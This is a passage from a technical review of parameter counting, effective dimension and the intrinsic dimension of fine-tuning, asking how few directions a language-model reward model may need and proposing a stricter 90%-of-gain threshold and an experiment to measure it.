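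Curth and colleagues argue that double descent in simple models comes from counting two different kinds of parameter as if they were the same. In Belkin's decision-tree experiment, the experimenters first raised the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree, then, once the tree could grow no further, by averaging over more trees. Extra leaves can cause overfitting, but averaging over more trees generally doesn't. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in test error by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

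In linear regression, once the number of features exceeds the number of data points, n, the minimum-norm solution becomes equivalent to compressing the features to n dimensions, without using the targets, and then fitting n coefficients. Adding more features improves those n dimensions but doesn't increase the number of coefficients fitted.

Curth and colleagues also replaced the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters, which measures how heavily a prediction depends on individual training labels. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, this number is n/k, where n is the number of training examples. When they plotted test error against the effective number for trees, boosting and linear regression, double descent disappeared and the traditional U-shaped curve returned. They left open whether the same is true of deep networks.

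### Counting the directions that the data determine

Wilson makes a similar case with polynomials. He adds a penalty that grows with the power of x, rather than limiting the number of terms. If the penalty doubles with each power, a given coefficient is penalized 1,024 times as heavily on x¹⁰ as on the constant term. The polynomial then uses high powers only where they are needed to fit the data. With a penalty of this type, a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ can fit pure noise perfectly, but it fits simple data with a simple curve and mostly doesn't overfit structured data.

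The effective dimension puts a number on how much of the capacity a model uses. It is

d_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + λ),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λᵢ of a matrix that describes how strongly the data constrain each direction in parameter space. For a linear model, the matrix comes from the training features. For a neural network, it is usually the Hessian, which records how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. The constant λ sets how strong the evidence must be before a direction counts. In a Bayesian linear model, each term is the share of the initial uncertainty about a direction that the data have removed.

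Suppose a model has 10,025 parameters, and the data constrain only a few directions strongly.

| Directions | Eigenvalue of each | Contribution if λ = 1 | Contribution if λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Total | | about 16 | about 5,025 |

With λ = 1, the 10,000 weak directions together count for about as much as one strong direction, and the effective dimension is 16. But the effective dimension depends heavily on λ, and it also grows with the number of weak directions. A billion weak directions, as there might be in a large language model, would contribute 100,000 even with λ = 1.

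Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied the measure to neural networks. They trained a network with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points and found that the loss was almost flat along the 2,000 least determined directions. Moving the weights by half the length of the weight vector along the 500 flattest directions didn't change the label the network gave to any point. A move about a hundredth as large along the three most determined directions substantially changed the network's decision boundary.

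In a larger experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width. Once the networks were wide enough to bring training loss close to zero, effective dimension and test loss both fell as width increased. They calculated effective dimension from the training data alone. Double descent was clear in test loss, but it appeared in test accuracy only after they corrupted 20% of the labels.

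Curth and colleagues object that this version of effective dimension can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it doesn't fall once the parameters outnumber the data points. The algebra supports them if λ and the scale of the features stay fixed, because adding a feature then can't lower any of the eigenvalues and therefore can't lower the sum. Maddox and colleagues report a fall in their own linear experiment, but it presumably comes from another part of the calculation, such as how they scaled the features.

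The Hessian also depends on the network's parameterization. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the curvature and so the effective dimension. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterization.

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity explains generalization. Wilson holds that bounds known for decades already explain why a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions does well. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a class of models, and say they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization. The two positions are closer than they appear, because the bounds Wilson relies on give stronger guarantees for models that were assigned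 a high weight before anyone saw the data, and only a few models can have a high weight. The guarantee comes from committing to those few models in advance, whether or not they are simple in any ordinary sense.

Maddox and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the data can determine at most as many directions as there are data points. The low-dimensional explanation requires the number of determined directions to be far below that limit, and none of these experiments measured that number for a reward model.

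## Measuring how few dimensions fine-tuning needs

Researchers have fine-tuned pretrained models on several language tasks along a few hundred or a few thousand random directions and kept at least 90% of full fine-tuning's score. This is good evidence that simple solutions exist for those tasks. No one appears to have published such a measurement for a reward model built on a language model, and the usual 90% threshold would be too lenient for a reward model.

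### Random subspace training

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). For a model with D weights, it works like this:

1. Freeze the starting weights, θ₀. In fine-tuning, these are the pretrained weights.
2. Draw a random map P that turns any list of d numbers into a list of D numbers, and freeze it too.
3. Set the model's weights to θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d), where θ_d is a list of d trainable numbers that all start at zero.
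4. Train θ_d by gradient descent on the ordinary loss.
5. Repeat with other values of d, and find the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. This is the intrinsic dimension, or d90.

Every weight can still change, but not independently of the others. If d is 2, training can only reach weights on a plane that passes through the pretrained weights. If d equals D and the map is a rotation, the method becomes ordinary training with rotated axes.

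Suppose a toy model has 1,000 weights, split into ten groups of 100, and it solves its task whenever the weights in each group add up to the right total. The weights must meet ten conditions, so almost any random subspace with ten dimensions contains a solution, and almost none with nine dimensions does. Li and colleagues calculated an intrinsic dimension of 10 for a toy problem like this, and random subspace training began to succeed at exactly d = 10. The threshold would still be 10 if the model had a million weights and the same ten conditions, because it depends on the number of conditions.

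The directions have to be random for this to work. Training only the first ten weights would fail, since they all belong to the same group and can't correct the other nine totals.

Researchers can't calculate the exact intrinsic dimension of a real network, so they search over values of d. The result is an upper bound, because better-chosen directions might reach the same performance with fewer dimensions. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023), for example, takes its directions from the path of an ordinary training run.

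### The Fastfood map and layer scaling

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. The first obstacle was the size of the map. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, an ordinary random matrix with d = 1,000 would take up 1.42 terabytes.

They used the Fastfood transform instead, which builds the map from simple pieces:

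M = H G Π H B.

B flips the signs of the inputs at random. H, a Hadamard matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1, mixes the inputs by adding and subtracting them. Π shuffles the results, G multiplies each one by a random number from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again. The product behaves much like a dense random matrix, but the program only has to store the signs, the shuffle and the multipliers. The number of steps grows with D log d instead of D × d, so for d = 1,000 it takes about a hundredth as many steps.

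Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a version that treats layers differently. For a model with m layers, it uses m of the d numbers as scales, one per layer:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ P(θ_(d−m))ᵢ.

Here λᵢ is the scale for layer i. Training can raise the scale of the layers that matter for a task and leave the others close to their pretrained weights. Multiplying two trained quantities makes the set of reachable weights slightly curved, but d numbers still describe every point in it.

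### Hundreds of dimensions for hundreds of millions of weights

The two main tasks were yes-or-no judgments about a pair of texts. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model judges whether one sentence paraphrases another. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task and model, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained at 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates at each value. They also put the new classification head through the map, so d counts every number that training can change.

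| Model | MRPC, layer-scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-scaled | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large needed 207 dimensions on MRPC, or about 18 training examples per dimension. On QQP it needed 774, or about 470 examples per dimension. These ratios would satisfy even the old rule about parameters and data points. BERT-Base has a lower ratio on MRPC, where it needed 1,608 dimensions, or 2.3 examples per dimension.

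QQP has nearly 100 times as many examples as MRPC, but RoBERTa-Large needed less than four times as many dimensions for it, and RoBERTa-Base needed the same number for both. If the models had been memorizing examples, the number of dimensions should have grown roughly in proportion to the data.

Small differences in the table mean little because nearly all the values lie on a grid with steps of about 16%. For example, 1,608 and 1,861 are adjacent values on the grid. Layer scaling lowered the dimension by more than one step in only three of the eight cases.

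Not every task has such a low dimension. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) searched by doubling d whenever the score stopped improving enough. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the search ended at 8,192 or 16,384 dimensions. On XSUM, where the model BART summarizes news articles, it ended between 17 million and 67 million for Rouge-1, a score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. For Rouge-2, which uses pairs of neighboring words, even half of BART's parameter count wasn't enough to reach the 90% mark.

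A reward model takes a whole response as input, much as a summarizer takes a whole article, but it outputs one number instead of text. That makes it more like the SNLI classifier, although judging a summary well may require many of the same capabilities as writing one.

### Why random directions can be enough

A random subspace is a very inefficient way to make any particular change to the weights, so it is surprising that training in one works at all. On average, the subspace contains only a fraction d/D of the squared length of a given direction. To move the weights one unit in a useful direction, training therefore has to move them about √(D/d) units in total, or about 1,300 units for RoBERTa-Large with 207 dimensions. Almost all of this movement is in directions that don't help, so training can only work if the loss is almost flat along most of them.

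Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, worked out how large d has to be if the loss is a quadratic bowl. The answer depends on how sharply the loss curves along each direction and how far the solution lies from the starting weights along that direction. An earlier analysis by Larsen and colleagues used the curvature but only the total distance, so it gave the same d whether the solution lay along steep directions or flat ones.

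Suppose the solution is one unit away, and any loss below 0.01 counts as success. Along a direction with curvature c, the loss at distance x from the solution is cx²/2. If the unit lies along a direction with curvature 100, the starting loss is 50. Training must correct that direction without disturbing the other steep ones, which takes about as many numbers as there are steep directions. If the unit lies along a direction with curvature 0.01, the starting loss is only 0.005 and no training is needed.

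If the loss is shaped like a bowl, training goes from failing to succeeding over a small increase in d, much as in the toy problem with ten totals. Cheng and colleagues report that their formula closely matched these transitions in controlled experiments. In full training runs, the transitions were also sharp but depended on the training procedure. A bowl is only a local approximation of a network's loss, so we should not expect it to hold exactly over a distance 1,300 times the useful change. It still explains why d90 can be tiny when D is enormous, because a pretrained model needs correcting along few steep directions and extra flat directions add little to d90.

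### Pretraining, model size and the generalization gap

If pretraining makes the dimension low, the dimension should fall as pretraining continues. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, they measured d90 on six datasets by a binary search between 100 and 4 million dimensions. d90 fell steadily on all six, although pretraining had used none of them. They set each checkpoint's target relative to its own full fine-tuning score, so the better checkpoints reached higher targets with fewer dimensions.

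Aghajanyan and colleagues also measured d90 on MRPC for existing models from eight families, and larger models generally needed fewer dimensions. But the families differ in how they were pretrained, and training one family at many sizes would have cost too much. One exception to the trend is BERT-Large, which needed more dimensions on MRPC than BERT-Base with the plain map.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made a cleaner comparison within one family, the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They added random noise to all the weights and counted how often a model's scores improved on tasks such as mathematics. The share of helpful perturbations rose with model size. Choosing the best of many perturbations and combining their answers greatly improved models with about 1.5 billion parameters or more, but did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion. This share is a different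 quantity from d90, but it fits the same account, because a search along a few random directions is more likely to find an improved model if such models are common near the pretrained weights.

For reward models, the result that matters most is about generalization. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured a relative generalization gap in accuracy,

(training accuracy − evaluation accuracy) / (1 − evaluation accuracy).

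The relative gap is the difference between training and evaluation accuracy, divided by the evaluation error. A five-point difference gives a relative gap of 0.5 when the accuracies are 95% and 90%, and 0.25 when they are 85% and 80%. In the pretraining experiment, a lower d90 went with higher evaluation accuracy, and across tasks it also went with a smaller relative gap. Dividing by the evaluation error can't have made the relative gap smaller at low d90, because it makes the same five points count for more in a more accurate model.

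If the checkpoints with the lowest dimensions had also had the largest gaps, it would be hard to believe that a low dimension prevents overfitting. But the correlation doesn't show that the low dimension caused the small gap. More pretraining gives a model better features, which could separately lower both the dimension and the gap. The checkpoints also came from a single training run, and any two quantities that improve steadily during a run will be correlated. Comparing datasets has a similar weakness, because an easy dataset will tend to give a model both a low dimension and a small gap.

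A better test would hold the checkpoint and dataset fixed, train at many values of d, and measure the gap in accuracy at each. If the gap grew with d and then leveled off at its value for full fine-tuning, we would know how much the restriction itself contributes. Aghajanyan and colleagues also proved a bound on test error that grows with d, not D, but it covers only models trained inside the subspace.

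### Changing the training data instead of the model

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, removed pretraining as a possible common cause by keeping the model fixed and varying how the training solutions were written. They wrote solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in 14 styles, including bare answers, long explanations and executable programs. They then trained Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on each style.

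Their measurement differs from d90 in three ways. They restricted training with low-rank adapters of various sizes instead of random subspaces. They measured accuracy on the training problems, not on new ones. And they used the same accuracy threshold for all 14 styles (63% for the larger model) because the styles differ in the best score they can reach.

Solution styles that needed fewer trained parameters tended to give better results on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the smaller one. These correlations hardly changed when Prasad and colleagues changed the accuracy threshold. For the larger model, solutions written as programs needed 1.49 million parameters, while bare answers needed more than 5 billion, which is possible because a full-rank adapter can have more parameters than the model itself. These counts depend on the adapters,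 so Prasad and colleagues rely only on the order of the counts.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across checkpoints, but the styles differ in more than dimension. The solutions' average surprisal per token under the untrained model predicted the results almost as well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. A familiar style may be easier to learn in every respect.

When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the solutions with incorrect ones, the 4-billion-parameter model needed 257 million parameters instead of 2 million for one style, and 2.7 billion instead of 3.9 million for another. Fitting contradictory examples takes far more parameters than fitting consistent ones. Preference labels are also noisy, so using training accuracy to measure the dimension of reward modeling would partly measure how many directions it takes to memorize labelers' disagreements. Using accuracy on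 new comparisons avoids this problem.

In the same experiments, the larger model did not always need fewer parameters. For bare answers, it needed 44 times as many as the smaller one, although it also had to reach a much higher accuracy. Larger models may need fewer dimensions only when the training data fit what they have already learned.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems using reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct final answer. Training 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

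Their method, TinyLoRA, resembles random subspace training, but it takes its directions partly from the model. It changes a weight matrix W to

W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest components of W (two of them in the main experiments), and the Pᵢ are small random matrices. Training keeps all of these frozen and changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so they can't store many labels, unlike the sine classifier with its unlimited digits.

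Supervised training on written solutions improved the model much less with the same number of trainable parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, while a written solution contains far more. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training did worse because it tries to fit all of that information, including a great deal that has nothing to do with getting the answer right, such as the choice of words.

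Reward-model training is supervised, but like reinforcement learning on GSM8K, it gets little information from each example. Each label carries at most one bit, so 64,832 comparisons supply at most about 8 kilobytes. The GSM8K runs made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three epochs, for a total of 90,000 rewards and a similar upper limit. Reward modeling might therefore need as few dimensions as reinforcement learning does. However, labelers often disagree, while a program that checks math answers is almost never wrong.

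The headline gain of 15 points is also open to doubt, because it may depend on how the researchers measured the starting point. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model a score of 76%, but their table for a second experiment lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and the 3-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models and found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at about 91%. Training four or fewer numbers raised its score by less than half a point. Prompts and answer-checking rules can change such scores considerably.

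Part of the gain may also come from presentation. Gan and Isola analyzed the answers that randomly perturbed versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave on GSM8K. The original model had worked out the correct answer but written it in the wrong format on 19.0% of the test problems, while the perturbed models solved another 12.3% that it had got wrong. Specifying the right format plausibly takes very few numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

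Kulkarni and colleagues found smaller gains in other models. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B improved by at most 1.9 points with four or fewer trained parameters. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, improved more on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. It gained 6.9 points with 4 trained parameters and 16.9 with 256, while a conventional low-rank adapter with 81 million parameters gained 28.5. Training 256 parameters therefore achieved about 60% of the adapter's gain, which is a large share for so few parameters but well short of 90%.

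### A stricter mark for reward models

The 90% threshold does not account for a model's score before fine-tuning. One table lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Ninety percent of 91.7% is 82.5%, which is below the model's starting score, so its d90 on GSM8K would be zero.

Reward models have a milder form of the same problem. If full fine-tuning reaches an accuracy of 70%, the 90% mark is 63%. But an untrained reward model already gets 50% by chance, so a subspace has to deliver only 13 of the 20 points that fine-tuning adds. A fairer mark would be

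starting score + 0.9 × (full score − starting score).

For this reward model, that is 68%. The same formula works for log loss, with a starting value of 0.69.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports the accuracy of fully fine-tuned reward models of several sizes on two preference datasets, rm-static and SHP. Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.4% on rm-static and 66.5% on SHP, which shows how low the usual threshold for measuring intrinsic dimension is.

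| Model and task | Starting score | Full score | Usual 90% mark | Share of the gain it requires | Mark at 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in the example | 50% | 70% | 63.0% | 65% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rm-static | 50% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 63% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SHP | 50% | 66.5% | 59.9% | 60% | 64.9% |
| SNLI classifier | 33% | 89.0% | 80.1% | 84% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.7% | 82.5% | None | 91.4% |

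On SHP, a reward model based on Pythia-70M reached 60.8% accuracy. This is enough to pass the usual threshold for Llama-3.2-3B, which is about 40 times larger, even though the smaller model achieves only about two thirds of the larger one's gain. The threshold is so loose that a very rough solution from a small subspace would also pass.

The stricter mark requires a larger test set. With 1,000 test comparisons, chance moves an accuracy of 70% by about 1.4 points in either direction, so 68% is hard to tell from 70%. With 10,000 comparisons, this variation falls below half a point.

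### The nearest measurements for reward models

Some experiments have trained reward models along restricted directions, but none measured the smallest number of directions that works. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared full fine-tuning with training only the head, using 8,000 comparisons. On new comparisons from the same source, full fine-tuning reached 66.1% accuracy, and the frozen model with a trained head reached 62.2%. The head alone passes the usual threshold of 59.5%, which is 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, but falls short of 64.5%, which is 90% of the gain over chance. Whether a few thousand directions, all in the last layer, are enough for this task therefore depends on which threshold is used.

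The frozen model also scored higher on one test from a different source, 68.8% against 65.1%, and about the same on another. Training the whole network on so little data seems to have damaged features that were useful elsewhere. The researchers add that full fine-tuning can overtake the frozen model given enough comparisons.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden vectors of small language models to predict which response people preferred. The classifiers were about 58% to 62% accurate on HH and 75% to 80% accurate on Nectar. Accuracy was usually within three points whether or not the language model had been trained on preferences, so pretraining had already supplied much of the relevant information. The paper argues that the HH result is close to the limit set by noise, because labelers agree only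 about 63% of the time. But as with the summarization data, the ceiling could be well above the agreement rate, perhaps as high as about 75%, and Berdoz and colleagues reached 70.2% with full fine-tuning. The two papers used different models and test sets, but a linear classifier probably misses a good part of what fine-tuning can learn from HH.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to random subspace training for rewards. It learned rewards from comparisons between short stretches of behavior, training along 200 directions with as few as 60 comparisons. The directions came from an initial training run, with random ones as an alternative. The result is weak evidence about how many directions a large pretrained model needs, because the reward models were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and no language pretraining,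 and the researchers chose 200 in advance. With more directions than comparisons, the method also had to rely on a prior that favors small changes.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on the summarization comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, training reward models at values of d from 100 to a few million and recording accuracy and log loss on both the training comparisons and new ones. Repeating the runs with shuffled labels would show how many arbitrary labels a subspace of each size can fit. If 90% of the gain in accuracy needed only a few thousand dimensions, there would be more than ten comparisons per dimension, and a simple solution would certainly exist. If it needed several hundred thousand, the low-dimensional explanation would be much weaker for reward models.

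The figures of 207 and 774 are only analogies for reward modeling until someone runs the same measurement on a reward model. MRPC and QQP resemble reward modeling because the model reads two texts and trains on a yes-or-no label. But their texts are only a sentence or two long, and people agree more often about paraphrases than about which of two good answers is better.

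## Whether ordinary fine-tuning stays in a low-dimensional subspace

Small random subspaces contain good solutions for several language tasks, but full fine-tuning is not restricted to them. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged that research had "yet to show that standard SGD optimizes in this low dimensional space" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary training on small batches). They added that experiments seemed to confirm that SGD does.

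Later experiments found that supervised fine-tuning can produce high-rank updates, while in reinforcement learning a tiny part of the update can account for nearly all of the improvement. None of these measurements was made on a reward model. Ordinary fine-tuning does stay in a low-dimensional subspace in one sense, but only because training uses a limited number of steps and examples, and the same would be true of a model that had memorized every label.

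### Four ways to count directions

Researchers who call fine-tuning low-dimensional may mean any of four things.

| Measurement | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Rank of an update matrix | Independent directions in the change to one weight matrix |
| Number of weights changed | Weights that end up different from their pretrained values |
| Dimension of the training path | Directions in parameter space needed to contain every set of weights visited during training |
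| Directions that carry the performance | Parts of the update that the model needs in order to keep its new score |

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Adding 0.001 to each weight on the diagonal changes only 0.02% of the weights, but the update has rank 4,096, the highest possible. Adding 0.001 to every weight in the matrix produces an update of rank 1. In both cases, the training path has one dimension if the weights moved in a straight line.

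A high rank doesn't rule out a low intrinsic dimension. In random subspace training, each direction changes almost every weight by a different random amount, so even one direction normally produces a full-rank change to every weight matrix. Training only the 207 numbers that were enough for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC would normally produce full-rank changes too.

A low rank doesn't guarantee a low dimension either. Specifying a rank-1 change to a matrix of this size takes 8,191 numbers. Specifying such a change for each of 200 matrices would take about 1.6 million, far more than the number of comparisons in a typical training set.

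A small number of directions can limit overfitting only if the training labels had little influence on which directions they are. After any training run, a straight line connects the pretrained weights to the final weights, so a single direction (the update itself) contains the whole solution. This is true even if the model memorized shuffled labels.

### Steep directions and useful directions

The idea that ordinary training stays in a small subspace owes much to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018). They trained small image classifiers from scratch on datasets with ten classes. The loss curved steeply along about ten directions, one per class, and was nearly flat along the rest. At each point they measured how much of the gradient g lay in the steep subspace:

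f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

This share began low and quickly rose to nearly 1. The steep subspace changed little after about the first hundred steps. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

The gradient lay mostly in the steep subspace even when they trained a network on random labels, which gave it only noise to learn, so the gradient's lying there can't explain good predictions on new data. Their second measure is about 0.87 for a typical direction in the steep subspace and close to zero for a random direction in the whole parameter space. For the gradient, it averaged about 0.96 in networks trained on handwritten digits and 0.86 in a network trained on the same digits with random labels.

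Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, then tested whether the steep directions were responsible for the progress. When they kept only the part of each update in the steep subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part, training worked as well as before, even though that part made up most of each update. They saw similar behavior with momentum and with adaptive optimizers, the kind developers normally use to fine-tune language models.

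This can happen in a narrow valley. Suppose the loss is 50a² + 0.005b², where a is the position across the valley and b is the position along it. At a = 0.01 and b = 10, the slope is 1 across the valley and 0.1 along it, so 99% of the squared gradient comes from the slope across. But a adds only 0.005 to the loss, while b adds 0.5. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.02 moves a from 0.01 to −0.01, which leaves its contribution to the loss unchanged. The same step moves b from 10 to 9.998, so the entire decrease in the loss comes from b.

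*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the range of step sizes that produces this effect, where steps along the steep directions raise the loss and steps along the flat ones lower it. In the valley above, the range is 0.02 to 200. *BSFA* (2025) reports a matching experiment, in which rescaling the steep part of each update hardly affected training speed, but rescaling the flat part affected it a great deal.

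The gradient's concentration is therefore poor evidence that learning uses only a few directions. But Song and colleagues' experiments don't show that learning needs millions of directions, because the flat subspace includes almost all of parameter space, and only a few of its directions may be useful. For example, *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that training worked almost as well when confined to either of two subspaces, one of about 750 dimensions and one of about 1,000. The subspaces came from analyzing how the final weights of a training run depended on its starting weights.

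### Directions taken from a finished run

*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* tested pretrained models more directly. The researchers fully fine-tuned BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base on eight language tasks, saving a checkpoint after each epoch, for 32 checkpoints per task (64 for the largest). From these they calculated the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. They then went back to the pretrained weights and retrained each layer along only those directions. The table gives the average score over the eight tasks.

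| Directions available in each layer | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| 32 random directions | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| 32 directions from a run on the same task | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| 7 directions from runs on the other tasks | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| All (full fine-tuning) | 82.1 | 85.4 |

Fine-tuning only along directions from the same task worked almost as well as full fine-tuning, and far better than using random directions. However, the first run had already used the labels to find the task's directions. Their subspace contained the fully fine-tuned weights, or something very close to them, so it almost certainly contained a good solution. The same method would presumably find 32 good directions for a run that had memorized shuffled labels.

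The seven directions from other tasks are better evidence because they were chosen without using the labels of the task being tested. They closed 54% of the gap between no training and full fine-tuning for BERT-Base, and 65% for RoBERTa-Base. Fine-tuning on different tasks evidently shares some useful directions. But the word embeddings and the output layer remained fully trainable, so seven numbers per layer undercounts the trainable parameters.

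The dimension of the training path is even easier to misread. Each step adds at most one dimension, and one epoch on the summarization comparisons takes only about 1,000 steps. An ordinary reward-model run on this data therefore stays in a subspace of at most about 1,000 dimensions, regardless of the labels or the model's size.

Paths can also look much simpler than they are. A random walk with very many steps, each in a new random direction in a space of enormous dimension, has no preferred direction. Yet in principal component analysis, the standard way to find a path's main directions, a single direction accounts for about 61% of the variation in position, and the top five account for about 89%. The kth direction's share is 6/(π²k²). Each position is the sum of all the earlier steps, so positions close together in time are nearly the same, and the path looks like a smooth curve. A training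 path with most of its variation in five directions may therefore be no simpler than a random one.

Measuring at a fixed length scale can also make a path's dimension seem to shrink. In *Deep learning, stochastic gradient descent and diffusion maps* (2022), training appeared to enter subspaces of lower and lower dimension because the steps became shorter while the measurement kept the same length scale. With a suitable scale, the dimension stayed stable after the first few steps.

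### The rank of a full update

Rank has a similar problem because it depends on how researchers treat very small components. Singular value decomposition splits any update matrix into rank-1 components and gives the size of each. Suppose one component has size 10 and the other 4,095 each have size 0.01. The matrix has rank 4,096, but the largest component accounts for 99.6% of its squared size. The stable rank, which divides the squared size of the whole matrix by that of its largest component, is almost exactly 1.

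In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) decomposed the updates from full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. The updates had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical low-rank adapters (for an adapter of rank 16, this would mean 160 to 1,600), and the rank grew as training continued. They point out that the earlier work behind low-rank adapters used tasks that are fairly easy for modern language models.

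Biderman and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning always produces a low-rank update. It is weaker evidence about reward models. Their experiments trained for up to 16 epochs on instruction data or on up to 20 billion tokens of text, which is much more training than one pass through a set of comparisons. The rank of the update grew during training, so a reward model's update may have a lower rank.

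In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) studied how the rank of a fine-tuning update depends on the size of the change. They trained a model with 31 million parameters on artificial facts, then fine-tuned it to alter some of them. For each weight matrix, they counted how many components it took to capture 95% of the update. Changing one fact took fewer than 40 of a possible 256 components, while changing ten facts or erasing a whole type of fact took far more.

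But a high-rank update didn't mean the task required one. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts in the same way, full fine-tuning produced a high-rank update, although an adapter of rank 32 could make the same edits. When they let only some of the model's layers change, the rank of these larger updates fell, in some cases to a tenth, and the edits still worked. They suggest that a model with more freedom makes more diffuse changes, which may slightly overfit the other examples in the training data.

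A simple solution existed here, but full fine-tuning found a more complicated one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a similar result in larger models, where adapters and full fine-tuning changed the weights in structurally different ways even when they did equally well on the task.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that much of an update can be irrelevant to the task. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with GRPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, and with evolution strategies, which tries random changes to all the weights and combines them according to how well each one does. On an arithmetic task, GRPO reached 74.5% accuracy, and evolution strategies reached 75.1% after 100 rounds.

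| After training on the arithmetic task | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 1.00 | 87.28 |
| Average stable rank | 60 | 1,100 |
| Weights almost unchanged | 88.0% | 3.8% |

Hoy and colleagues attribute the difference to a random walk. Most directions hardly affect the task, so evolution strategies gets no useful signal about them and drifts. After T rounds, the squared length of the drift should be about α²DT/N, where α is the learning rate, D is the number of weights and N is the number of random changes tried in each round. With their values of α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30, and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a length of about 87. Random drift can therefore account for almost all of the update's length.

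Gradient descent drifts much less, because the gradient is nearly zero along a nearly flat direction. But noise from small batches and wrong labels can add components that don't help with the task. The rank of an update can therefore exceed the number of directions that matter, and the update can also be longer and change more weights than the task requires.

Theory doesn't settle whether to expect low-rank updates from fine-tuning. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that gradient descent favors low-rank changes, but these proofs apply almost entirely to deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and so can represent only linear functions.

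### The part that carries the improvement

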